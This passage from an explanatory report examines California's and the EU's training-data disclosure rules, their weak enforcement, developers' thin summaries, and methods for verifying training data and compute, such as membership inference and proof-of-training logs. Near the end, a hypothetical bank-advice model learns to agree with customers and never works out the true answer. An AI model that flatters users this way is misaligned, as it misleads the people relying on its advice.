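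The Stanford paper centers on a table that matches each aim of disclosure policy with the least disclosure that could achieve it. One aim is to assure authors that a developer has respected their copyright. California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires a developer to state whether its datasets include any copyrighted material. Copyright covers a text from the moment someone writes it, so nearly every large collection of web pages includes copyrighted material, and a novelist learns almost nothing from a yes. Shen and colleagues conclude that she needs membership access, which no current policy requires.

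She would also have to trust the answer, because only someone with access to the training data could confirm it. Some data owners have gained access through litigation, as in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, where a US district court allowed them to inspect the company's training data. Even confirmation that her book was used might not help the novelist, since courts could decide that training on it is fair use, an exception in American law that lets people use protected works without permission.

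The table also covers representativeness, or how closely the make-up of the data matches the people the model will serve. A developer of a medical system might write that its records come from forty hospitals in six countries. A reader could conclude that the developer tried to collect varied data, but could not tell how many of the patients were over eighty. According to Shen and colleagues, an auditor needs either a large enough random sample or all of the data to measure representativeness. The sample has to be random because a developer who picked the documents could make almost any collection look balanced.

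Earlier projects had tried to measure how open developers were about data. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman and others introduced in 2023, had ten indicators on the subject, including the size of the data and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material. In the Stanford paper, Bommasani, Klyman and their colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a better result on each indicator is supposed to achieve. A developer can do well on the copyright indicator without telling the novelist anything about her book. The Data Provenance Initiative had a narrower subject, and in 2023 it audited the licences and attribution of AI datasets on a large scale. Such an audit can trace a dataset to its original sources, but it helps with a particular model only if the developer has named the datasets it used.

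Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the laws focus on the wrong details. A list of what a dataset contains leaves out the practices, standards and reasons behind it. For example, two developers who start from the same web pages may disagree about which pages count as high-quality, but their lists of sources would look the same.

### What the two laws require

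Shen and colleagues traced how AB 2013 became vaguer as it moved through the California legislature after its introduction in January 2024. After opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and technical feasibility, committees reduced the required "description" of the data to a "high-level summary". Later amendments let developers give the number of data points as a general range and limited the law to generative AI, which produces text, images and similar content.

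Mondaq's legal commentary *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* sets out all twelve items listed in the final law, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, and the dates of collection and first use. Six of the twelve begin with "whether", such as whether the developer bought or licensed the data and whether it contains personal information. A developer can satisfy most of those six with one word. The law does not define how much detail a high-level summary needs.

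The European disclosure duty comes from Article 53 of the EU AI Act, and providers fulfil it by filling in a template that the European Commission published in July 2025. The consultation beforehand drew more than 430 responses, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

| | California AB 2013 | EU training-data summary |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Generative AI systems open to the public, if released since January 2022 | General-purpose AI models on the EU market, including openly licensed ones |
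| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market, 2 August 2027 |
| Format | Any, on the developer's website | The Commission's template, on the provider's website and wherever it distributes the model |
| Web sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | The top 10 per cent of domain names, by volume of content collected |
| Who enforces it | No named agency; probably the state's Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office |
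| Highest penalty | $2,500 per violation | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The European template is more demanding, but it leaves large gaps. If a developer collected pages from ten million domains, the list would include only one million of them, probably leaving out most small personal websites. In the opinion piece *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), the European think tank Open Future complains that providers may also give broad ranges for the size and composition of the data, where it had proposed exact figures.

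Disclosures also leave a gap when one model is built on another. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a company that refines someone else's model has to name the original model but only has to disclose the data it used for refining. If the original developer has published nothing, readers have no information about most of the training. The same problem arises when a company distills a large model into a small one, because it has to disclose only a limited amount of data.

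### Enforcement in California

AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to any agency or provide for checking what developers write. Shen and colleagues expect the Attorney General to bring cases under the state's Unfair Competition Law, with a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one missing summary as one violation, a company of any size would owe at most $2,500. A European fine of 3 per cent of yearly turnover would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

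Individuals can also sue, but only if the missing disclosure itself cost them money. An illustrator whose drawings ended up in a training set can complain about the copying, but would struggle to show that the developer's silence about it caused her a separate financial loss. If she won, she could get a court order or her money back but no penalty payment, so she has more to gain from a copyright lawsuit.

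A detailed summary of training data could help someone bring a copyright or privacy case against the developer, which gives the developer a reason not to write it. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally prefer the small risk of a penalty under AB 2013 to the larger risk of a lawsuit based on its own published statements. Stricter wording in the law would make this problem worse unless the penalties also rose, because a more informative summary exposes the developer to more claims.

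Food labels, the model for many proposals on AI data, show that a disclosure duty can achieve little without checks. Shen and colleagues report that when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, 48 per cent of the products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Both agencies employ many scientists, but few government bodies have staff who understand AI training. Outsiders also have much weaker tools for checking a description of training data against a finished model than food inspectors have for measuring the vitamins in a carton of juice.

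xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, wants the courts to block AB 2013. It sued on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, three days before the law took effect. The company argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution by making it reveal trade secrets, and the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The privacy association IAPP notes that it also relies on the Fourteenth Amendment. As PPC Land (2026) reported, Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win.

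xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November, the judges of the federal appeals court for the region, the Ninth Circuit, appeared sceptical of the company's position, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They referred to recent decisions in which their court had upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. This appeal concerns only the temporary suspension, so the lower court would still have to decide whether the law is constitutional.

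### Enforcement in the European Union

The Commission could not enforce the European disclosure duty during its first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and divides them into two sets. One dealt with safety and security. The other went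 to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office about compliance. Those companies had to explain how they follow EU copyright rules and provide the missing summaries.

If that account is right, more than 30 companies had published no detailed summary a year after the duty began. Some of them may not have been late, because companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. The count may also leave out companies that had published nothing but were already talking to the AI Office, since they would not have received this request.

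Press reports describe the requests differently. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report from October, says the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. The Commission had not named the companies, so readers could not tell which large developers were among them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes a request as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law but, according to Mondaq, a company that ignores one or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 3 per cent of its turnover.

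### What developers have published

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all posted documents under California's AB 2013. OpenAI's is short. In the passage that Shen and colleagues quote, the company lists publicly available data, data obtained through partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which a model or other program generates. OpenAI had already named the first three in the document it released with GPT-5 in August 2025, almost five months before the law took effect. Mentioning synthetic data is an improvement, but a reader of the earlier document would learn little else from that passage.

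Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube to the Gemini models, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Because the statement covers so many products, readers cannot tell how the data used for one differs from the data used for another. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law, with some information on how it acquires and processes data. Shen and colleagues still judged that none of the three documents was specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

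In Europe, smaller developers did better. In a study supported by Mozilla, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz graded five published summaries (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). Their grading drew on research and standards for quality management in software, and was intended to help the Commission judge whether a provider had written its summary in good faith and with enough detail. Four summaries passed, and Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI initiative, received top marks throughout, and Hugging Face's SmolLM also clearly met the Act's standard.

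Five summaries are a small sample, and most came from developers who already favour openness, so the high pass rate is weak evidence of how well a typical provider would do. But small research teams completed the template, which weakens the excuse that it is too burdensome. As of March 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI, and suspected that the companies were taking advantage of the year without enforcement.

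Open Future had found the same pattern in December 2025 in the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models. Each contained a sentence or a short paragraph about training data. All three companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which committed them to publishing the summary.

This record supports the view that poor execution is to blame, at least on questions of provenance. The novelist cannot find out whether a developer used her book because neither law gives her a way to look it up, California's carries hardly any penalty, and Europe's was not enforced for a year. Judging by Apertus, developers can at least meet the European standard when they want to. It is much less certain that stricter rules would also help someone who wants to know how a model behaves.

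### If every model has the same sources

The think tank Open Future suspects that the companies are silent because all the major developers pretrain their models on much the same material, namely all the publicly available data they can get. This would create a problem for disclosure itself. Open Future expects that the developers' lists of the most heavily used domains would be nearly identical even if they filled in the European template properly.

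This was a prediction, made before the largest developers had published such lists. But the short statements fit it, since OpenAI, Google and Mistral all name public web data, third-party material and user data. Shen and colleagues describe pretraining as throwing everything in, and say companies differ mostly in the data they use for narrower goals, such as making a model safer or closer to users' preferences.

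Models trained on nearly the same web pages still behave differently. Suppose one company's model often invents legal citations and a competitor's rarely does, but both companies publish the same list of domains. The shared list cannot explain the difference, so the cause must be something it leaves out. One developer may have taken 30 per cent of its text from a site that supplied 5 per cent of the other's, filtered out more low-quality pages, or rewarded its model in post-training for admitting that it did not know.

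Those choices are also the ones companies most want to keep secret. Mondaq reports that many regard how they select, mix and clean their datasets as the secret recipe behind their models. Open Future argues that a properly completed European summary would reveal no meaningful trade secrets, because every company's list would look alike. If so, xAI's fears about disclosure would be exaggerated for such a summary. But lists that look alike would also be of little use for comparing models, and a summary that explained how the models differ would come much closer to the information that companies have some reason to protect.

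Disclosure also puts less pressure on developers when they use similar sources, which is part of what Shen and colleagues mean by the impact gap. A customer who objects to training on copyrighted news articles can act on a summary only if some other model was trained without them, and every model that writes good news copy may have learned from such articles. Companies may also respond to a disclosure rule in unintended ways. After the United States required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, since companies risked less by declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could likewise state, as Google has, that its data may contain copyrighted and personal material, and leave its practices unchanged.

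Shen and colleagues doubt that most consumers would read a full account of a model's data. American home buyers already face 50 different disclosure forms for a federal home loan, which have not stopped predatory lending. Shen and colleagues would rather have lawmakers design disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who could interpret them for everyone else. A standard format, which Europe has and California lacks, could help these readers.

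### Copyright, privacy and behaviour

Defenders of the data laws can reply that legislators did not pass them to explain how models behave. In Europe this is largely true of the training-data summary. The European Commission's explanatory notice to the template puts the interests of copyright holders first and people's rights over their personal data second. For those purposes, it does not matter if every developer publishes the same list. A publisher that finds its website on every list learns that it may have a claim against every developer.

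The reply is weaker for California. Shen and colleagues found that the legislature's judiciary committee, when considering AB 2013, expected data transparency to help reduce bias and false or otherwise problematic output, and to ease copyright and privacy problems. The California Labor Federation supported the bill partly because employers might use AI to assess workers or job applicants, and it wanted workers to know what data was used in those decisions.

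The state has since defended the law in similar terms. In MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the disclosures will help consumers choose between AI models. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which presents a brief supporting transparency, likewise says that such laws help users make informed decisions. A consumer who wants to avoid companies that train on personal data could use the disclosures this way if the companies' answers differed. But the twelve items in AB 2013 contain very little information about a model's behaviour, which a consumer would need to choose one that gives sound medical advice or treats job applicants fairly.

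Besides requiring a public summary, European law has a data rule that is meant to affect behaviour. To prevent harm and discrimination, Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those for health care or criminal justice, to use training data that is sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

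Shen and colleagues accept that data quality matters, but they argue that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. It isn't necessary because a developer can correct for an unbalanced dataset during training. For example, if speakers of a regional dialect wrote 10 per cent of the examples, the developer can give each of those examples nine times the weight of the others, so that the dialect has as much total influence on training as all the remaining text. An auditor who counted the examples would find an imbalance that the developer had already corrected.

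Representative data isn't enough either, because the developer makes many further choices that affect the result. Even a dataset that matches the population perfectly can contain its prejudices, and a model can learn them. An earlier model trained on news articles, for example, learned to associate women with homemaking. In post-training, graders who prefer one social group's answers could push a model towards that group's views, even if its pretraining data was balanced.

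A record of how the developer processed its data might reveal the extra weight on the dialect, if the developer applied it while preparing the dataset. But a developer can get the same effect by changing the training algorithm, and Shen and colleagues note that no current transparency requirement covers algorithm design. An auditor who has the full dataset and measures the imbalance exactly could therefore still be wrong about whether the finished model treats dialect speakers worse.

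## Whether an outsider can verify what went into a model

Stricter disclosure rules would help only if someone could check what developers write. A verifier would have to catch two kinds of error in a list of training data. The list may include material the developer never used, such as a safety dataset that looks good in a summary, or omit material the developer did use, such as a collection of pirated books.

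Shen and colleagues use "precision" for whether the developer used everything on its list of training sources, and "recall" for whether the list includes everything the developer used. Precision is easier to check because the verifier knows what to look for. She can pick a hundred entries at random and test whether the developer used each one. To check recall, she can test for a particular unlisted book if she suspects it was used, but to rule out every unlisted source she would have to test for every existing text that isn't on the list.

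*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would hold training data, describes how a developer could train a model on a private collection scraped from the web and then train it further on the trust's data. If the developer's record listed only the trust's data, every entry would be accurate, but the record would omit the private collection.

Some entries, such as those about consent or payment, cannot be checked by testing the model. Shen and colleagues suggest that any challenge to these entries may have to come from workers, suppliers or consumers who know the record is wrong.

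### Membership inference

Membership inference tests, from a model's outputs, whether a given item was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied the basic case, in which the tester has the item and can query the model but can't see inside it. They showed that models trained through commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon could be vulnerable to this test. One of their datasets came from hospital discharges, where the fact that someone's record was included is itself sensitive.

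With language models, testers usually look at the loss. Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it sees, so a low loss on a poem may mean that the poem was in the training data. But some texts are easy to predict anyway, and a nursery rhyme will have a low loss in almost any model. The tester therefore has to estimate what the loss would have been without training on the text. The strongest methods do this with reference models, which the tester trains herself:

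1. She trains many models of the same design as the target, each on a random half of a large collection, so that about half of them see any given text.
2. She measures every reference model's loss on the text. This gives her one set of values from models that saw it and another from models that did not.
3. She measures the target model's loss on the same text.
4. She compares how well that value fits each set.

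Suppose the average loss on the poem is 2.9 among the models trained on it and 3.1 among the others, and the target's loss is 2.9. If individual models typically differ from their group's average by 0.3, the target's loss is only weak evidence that it was trained on the poem.

Researchers often report the accuracy of such tests as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the test scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

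In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests for whether a text was in a model's training data, none of which requires training new models. They mainly tested the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile. Because the Pile is public, the researchers knew which texts were in the training data. No test reached an AUC of 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, on any kind of text except code from GitHub.

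Some earlier papers had reported much better results, but Duan and colleagues attributed this to a flawed comparison. The texts from outside the training data were newer than those inside it, so a test could succeed by detecting differences between older and newer writing.

They gave two main reasons for the poor results. First, developers usually train on an enormous collection about once, so a single text leaves little trace. Second, texts overlap, so a model may have seen much of a text that was never in its training set. On average, 32.5 per cent of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles held back from training also appeared in the training data, and for GitHub code the figure was 76.9 per cent.

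The earlier tests might still have done poorly only because they used less compute. To check this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on parts of C4, Google's collection of web text. Their main tests used 128 reference models. The results were clearly better than guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. The highest value was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model reached only 0.553.

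Repetition made the test more accurate. Training a model with 44 million parameters on half the data twice, instead of all of it once, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. For a larger model, the AUC reached 0.797 after ten passes through the training data. So a tester is more likely to detect a source that the developer repeated often than one used only once.

For one model, Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that their test most confidently placed in the training data, and found that 287 of them were not in it. If authors had sued over all 1,000 texts, more than a quarter of the accusations would have been false.

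Unlike an outsider, these researchers knew the target's design and could draw on the same data. Tests that use less computation should therefore do no better under the same conditions. But the largest commercial models are far bigger than any in the experiment, and Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were easier to test when they held the amount of data fixed. The experiment does not establish how accurate such a test would be on a leading commercial model.

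### From one document to a whole collection

A publisher with thousands of articles has a better chance of showing that a model was trained on its work than an author with one poem. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) combined the weak signals from individual paragraphs into tests of whole documents and collections. They argue that membership inference works on large language models, but only with multiple documents.

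Averaging scores across many documents can make a weak test much more accurate. Suppose a test has an AUC of 0.55 on single documents, and the scores are independent and follow a bell curve. Averaging the scores of 100 documents would raise the AUC to about 0.90, and averaging 400 would raise it to about 0.99. The gain would be smaller in practice because articles from one publisher resemble one another, so their scores are not independent.

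Even a test that reliably separates collections used in training from those that were not may not convince a court. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that the accuser must show how rarely the test would flag a model trained without her data. To measure this false positive rate, she would need versions of the same model trained without her data, which she cannot make because she doesn't know what else was in the training set. She also could not afford to retrain a large model.

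The available substitutes also have problems. An accuser can run the test on articles published after the model's training ended, but newer articles differ from older ones in other ways. She can compare a published article with unpublished drafts, but other websites may have quoted the published version. Training on those quotations could make the published version score as more familiar than the drafts, even if the developer had excluded the original.

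Zhang and colleagues prefer methods that avoid this problem, and one of them is to plant a random marker in advance. Suppose a news publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article before posting it. Once a model comes out, the publisher measures the model's loss on the number and on the alternatives. If N numbers were equally likely and the publisher accepts any rank up to k as evidence, then:

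false positive rate ≤ k / N

A publisher can test whether a model was trained on an article by adding a random nine-digit number to the page and later checking how highly the model ranks that number among the billion possibilities. A model that had never seen the number would have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of ranking it first, and at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking it among the top 1,000. A high rank is therefore much stronger evidence of training on the page than a low loss on the article itself. But the publisher has to add the number before developers collect the page, so a novelist cannot use the method for books already in circulation. The method also cannot show what other sources the developer used.

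### What counts as included

Zhang and colleagues accept a model's word-for-word recitation of a substantial passage as sound evidence that the passage was in its training data. An experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, makes that inference less direct.

Researchers trained models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the data and trained a new model on what remained. The new model could still complete up to about 40 per cent of the deleted passages.

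The model had learned most of these passages from material that the deletion missed. The researchers searched the original data for a random selection of the passages the model could still reproduce and found near-copies of every one. A search for exact copies would miss, for example, a quotation with one changed word. Other passages followed patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, that a model can continue without having seen the passage itself.

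Liu and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that removed any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a recorded passage. The share of passages that a new model could complete fell to about 1 per cent, and more of those were simple patterns. The experiment shows that removing a text from a dataset may not remove what the text contains, but given this drop, it does not suggest that models can reproduce a novel they have never encountered.

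*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication that used a model with about 1 billion parameters. Many of the memorised passages it found were software licences and other boilerplate, which appear on many web pages in slightly different forms. The 40 per cent figure therefore should not be taken as an estimate for novels or newspaper articles.

Whether a text counts as included in the training data depends on how closely another text must match it. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4's training data for overlap, while Meta looked for shared runs of 8 tokens for Llama 3. A search tool that counts only exact copies may report a novel as absent even though the model can reproduce paragraphs of it learned from reviews, while a tool that counts any shared run of five tokens will report nearly every book as present. Liu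 and colleagues also showed that someone can exploit such a definition by teaching a model a text that the definition would classify as absent.

A model's failure to reproduce a text does not show that the text was absent from its training data. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the texts that their membership test had correctly identified as training data. They calculated that even the easiest one would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

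### Re-running parts of the training

A verifier can learn much more if the developer cooperates. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that developers keep a log detailed enough for someone else to repeat the training. The log records the model's design, the training settings, checkpoints (copies of the model's parameters saved during training), and the data used to get from each checkpoint to the next. Its original purpose was to let a developer prove that it had done the work of training a model it claimed to own.

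The basic check works as follows:

1. The verifier chooses two neighbouring checkpoints.
2. She starts from the earlier one and trains on the data listed in the log, in the same order and with the same settings.
3. She compares her result with the later checkpoint. Identical runs on real hardware differ slightly, so she allows a small difference relative to how far the parameters moved.

This check can address both precision and recall. If the developer skipped much of the listed data, or used a lot of unlisted data between the two checkpoints, the verifier will probably get noticeably different parameters. But the log has to go back to the random values that training started from. Otherwise, the developer in the data-trust example could train on its private collection first and start the log afterwards.

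Researchers later found that a dishonest developer could use false logs to pass the checks in early protocols. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a stricter version, proof-of-training-data, which should work even against a developer willing to use more computing power on deception than on the original training. The developer commits to the random starting values and the order of the data in a way the verifier can confirm.

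Repeating the whole training run would be the most thorough check, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers together. Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that needs less computing power and that the verifier can apply to every part of the log. It relies on a temporary effect they observed in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. Just after a model trains on a text, its loss on that text is unusually low compared with its loss on new texts, and the difference gradually fades. If the log is accurate, this effect should be strongest at the checkpoint right after the listed data.

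The test also gives a rough upper limit on how much of the listed data the developer skipped. The verifier takes texts that the developer kept out of training and measures how much the model improved on each between two checkpoints. She marks the level below which the worst 10 per cent fall. If the developer had skipped all the listed data, about 10 per cent of the listed texts should fall below that level too. If only 3 per cent do, the developer skipped at most about 30 per cent:

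largest share skipped ≈ 3% / 10% = 30%

The true share is probably lower, since a few texts will fall below the level even when the developer used everything.

In the experiments, these methods caught many kinds of false logs, including every type of attack then known in proof-of-learning research. They added as little as 1.3 per cent to the compute of the original training run. If the same share held for a model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, verification would take about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand A100 chips running at their rated speed could do this in about two and a half weeks, at a cost a well-funded regulator could afford.

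Small omissions are much harder to catch. Suppose the verifier re-runs 30 randomly chosen segments of a 1,000-segment log and recognises any false ones among them. She has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment if the log contains 100, but only a 3 per cent chance if it contains one. Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a change to a few items. Their method would suit a regulator checking whether a developer hid a large collection of material on computer attacks, but not the novelist, who needs to know about one book.

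Choi and colleagues describe their verification methods as heuristics without a mathematical guarantee, and hope that other researchers will look for new attacks. The verifier needs access to the training data and the model's parameters, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues assume the verifier can be trusted to protect them and leave more private versions to future work.

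### Why the final weights are not enough

*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, notes that a model's parameters, also called weights, do not link back to its training data by default. This is an obstacle for a verifier who wants to work out the training data from the finished model instead of the log. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021), a study of requests to delete personal data from models, describes a second, theoretical obstacle.

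In each step of training, the computer calculates how each example in a small batch would change the model's parameters, then applies the average change. Different batches can produce the same average. For example, one batch might contain two examples that would raise a parameter by 2 and 4 units, while another contains two that would raise it by 1 and 5. Both batches raise the parameter by 3, so nobody can tell from its new value which one the developer used.

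A real model has billions of parameters, so it is much harder to find different data that produce exactly the same training steps. But Thudi and colleagues showed that different data could produce the same steps to within a small margin of error for standard models and datasets. Two datasets can therefore produce effectively the same model, even if only one contains a particular person's records. The researchers concluded that nobody can formally prove from the weights, or even from the sequence of checkpoints, that a developer did not use a given item.

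Some logs are still useful. According to Choi and colleagues, researchers had forged such logs only for small networks and under looser rules, and a developer can prevent forgery by fixing the data order in advance. But the developer cannot do this after training, and if a model was trained without a log, inspecting the weights later cannot fully replace one.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

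Thudi and colleagues recommend verifiable computation, in which a developer proves mathematically that it carried out a stated procedure. In a cryptographic proof of training, the developer publishes a fingerprint of its dataset, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. It then generates a proof that running the agreed training program on data with that fingerprint produces the finished model. A verifier can check the proof without repeating the training and, if it is a zero-knowledge proof, without seeing the data.

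Such a proof would address precision and recall together, because any skipped or added item would change the computation. It would also remove the need to trust a verifier with trade secrets. But it would not reveal what the fingerprinted data contains. To learn whether a novel is in it, the verifier would need access to the data or a second proof about its contents.

The main obstacle is that producing the proof takes much more computation than the work it proves. Even if the proof cost only ten times as much as training, a run that used $70 million of computing would need another $700 million for the proof. In 2023, Choi and colleagues called such methods impractically slow, so they turned to re-running samples instead. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) described research on verifiable training as at an early stage, and noted that developers tended to make general claims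 about their data that nobody could verify.

The assessment had changed little by April 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed cryptographic proof-of-training as technically plausible but still in need of research and development, and noted that zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient for large-scale training. These proofs therefore cannot yet verify models large enough to fall under compute thresholds.

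### Checking the compute figure

Compute should be easier to verify than data, yet *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that regulation in the EU, the United States and the UK has relied on figures that developers report themselves. None of the three has an independent technical way to confirm them. The paper reviews 20 possible hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, which are at very different stages of readiness:

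| Check | Readiness | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Usable now | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | They miss companies' own data centres and work split between providers |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough checks | That a large computing facility is running | AI training can look like other heavy computing, such as climate simulation |
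| On-site inspection | Usable now | Which chips a facility contains | It takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous |
| Timing signals to locate chips | Near-term | Where a chip is | It does not show what the chip computes |
| Secure processing areas on chips | Needs research and development | Which program ran, without exposing the data | Existing versions do not cover jobs spread over many chips |
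| Tamper-resistant operation counters | Needs research and development | How many operations a chip performed | Working prototypes do not yet exist |

Billing records are the most practical starting point, but they give only an upper limit on the computation used. If a developer rents 10,000 A100 chips for ten weeks, the chips can perform at most 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. At 60 per cent of their rated speed, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the European threshold, but at 40 per cent it is 7.6 × 10²⁴, which is below it. The records also do not show how much of the computation went into the released model rather than failed experiments.

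Cloud companies could add software that recognises AI training from patterns in power and network use. In one test, such software correctly identified training 95 per cent of the time across ten model designs. Researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

Chips could also count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Rules that depend on such counters therefore could not work before the end of the decade.

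As with data, a verifier has to ask what the developer left out. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines ways to find undeclared computing facilities under an international agreement. It cites work by Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities containing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. That search covered only large sites, so a more thorough one would find more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, though not necessarily to a building.

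Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Even 10,000 of the older, slower A100 chips could reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a little over five weeks at their rated speed. A hidden facility near that size could therefore train a model that crosses the threshold. This is a serious problem for a treaty between rival states, but it is less pressing for the EU AI Act because most developers of very large models are well-known companies that want to sell them openly.

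### What a verified record would leave open

If these problems were solved and a regulator had a complete and accurate record of one model's training, the novelist could find out whether her book was in the data, provided everyone agreed on what counts as a copy. She still would not know from the data alone whether the supplier had permission to sell it. If the data included text written by another company's model, the record, like the public summaries, would not show what that model had learned from.

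A verified record could help the regulator decide what to test. Choi and colleagues suggest that an auditor who knows a model's training data can examine it more effectively, for instance by focusing on computer attacks if the data includes many texts on how to carry them out. But the regulator could not tell from the number of such texts whether the model can break into a hospital's network, or whether it would refuse if asked. Even if she used the full log to train a second copy of the model, she would still have to test that copy to find out what it does.

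## The view that the link from training to behaviour is not understood

Some researchers think that even a complete training log cannot replace tests of the model, because no science can predict from the data and methods used how the finished model will act in situations its training did not cover. If they are right, longer disclosure forms and better checks would help establish a model's provenance but do little to support conclusions about its behaviour.

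Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case for this view in *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. They argue that developers do not understand how changes in data change a model's behaviour, even though most alignment methods work by changing the data. The paper does not discuss disclosure laws, but if they are right, an outsider who reads a record of the data is unlikely to understand more than the developer does.

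### Different solutions to the same training data

Training pushes a model towards low loss on its training data, but many different parameter settings can achieve that. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress that these solutions may reach their answers in different ways. For example, a bank might train a model on conversations between customers and good advisers. Customers' guesses are usually right, so the model could do well by working out the true answer or, more simply, by agreeing with the customer. The two methods would give different answers only when a customer was wrong.

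More or better data does not always settle which solution the model learns. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, gives each solution an approximate score when the number of training examples, n, is large:

score ≈ n × loss + λ × log n

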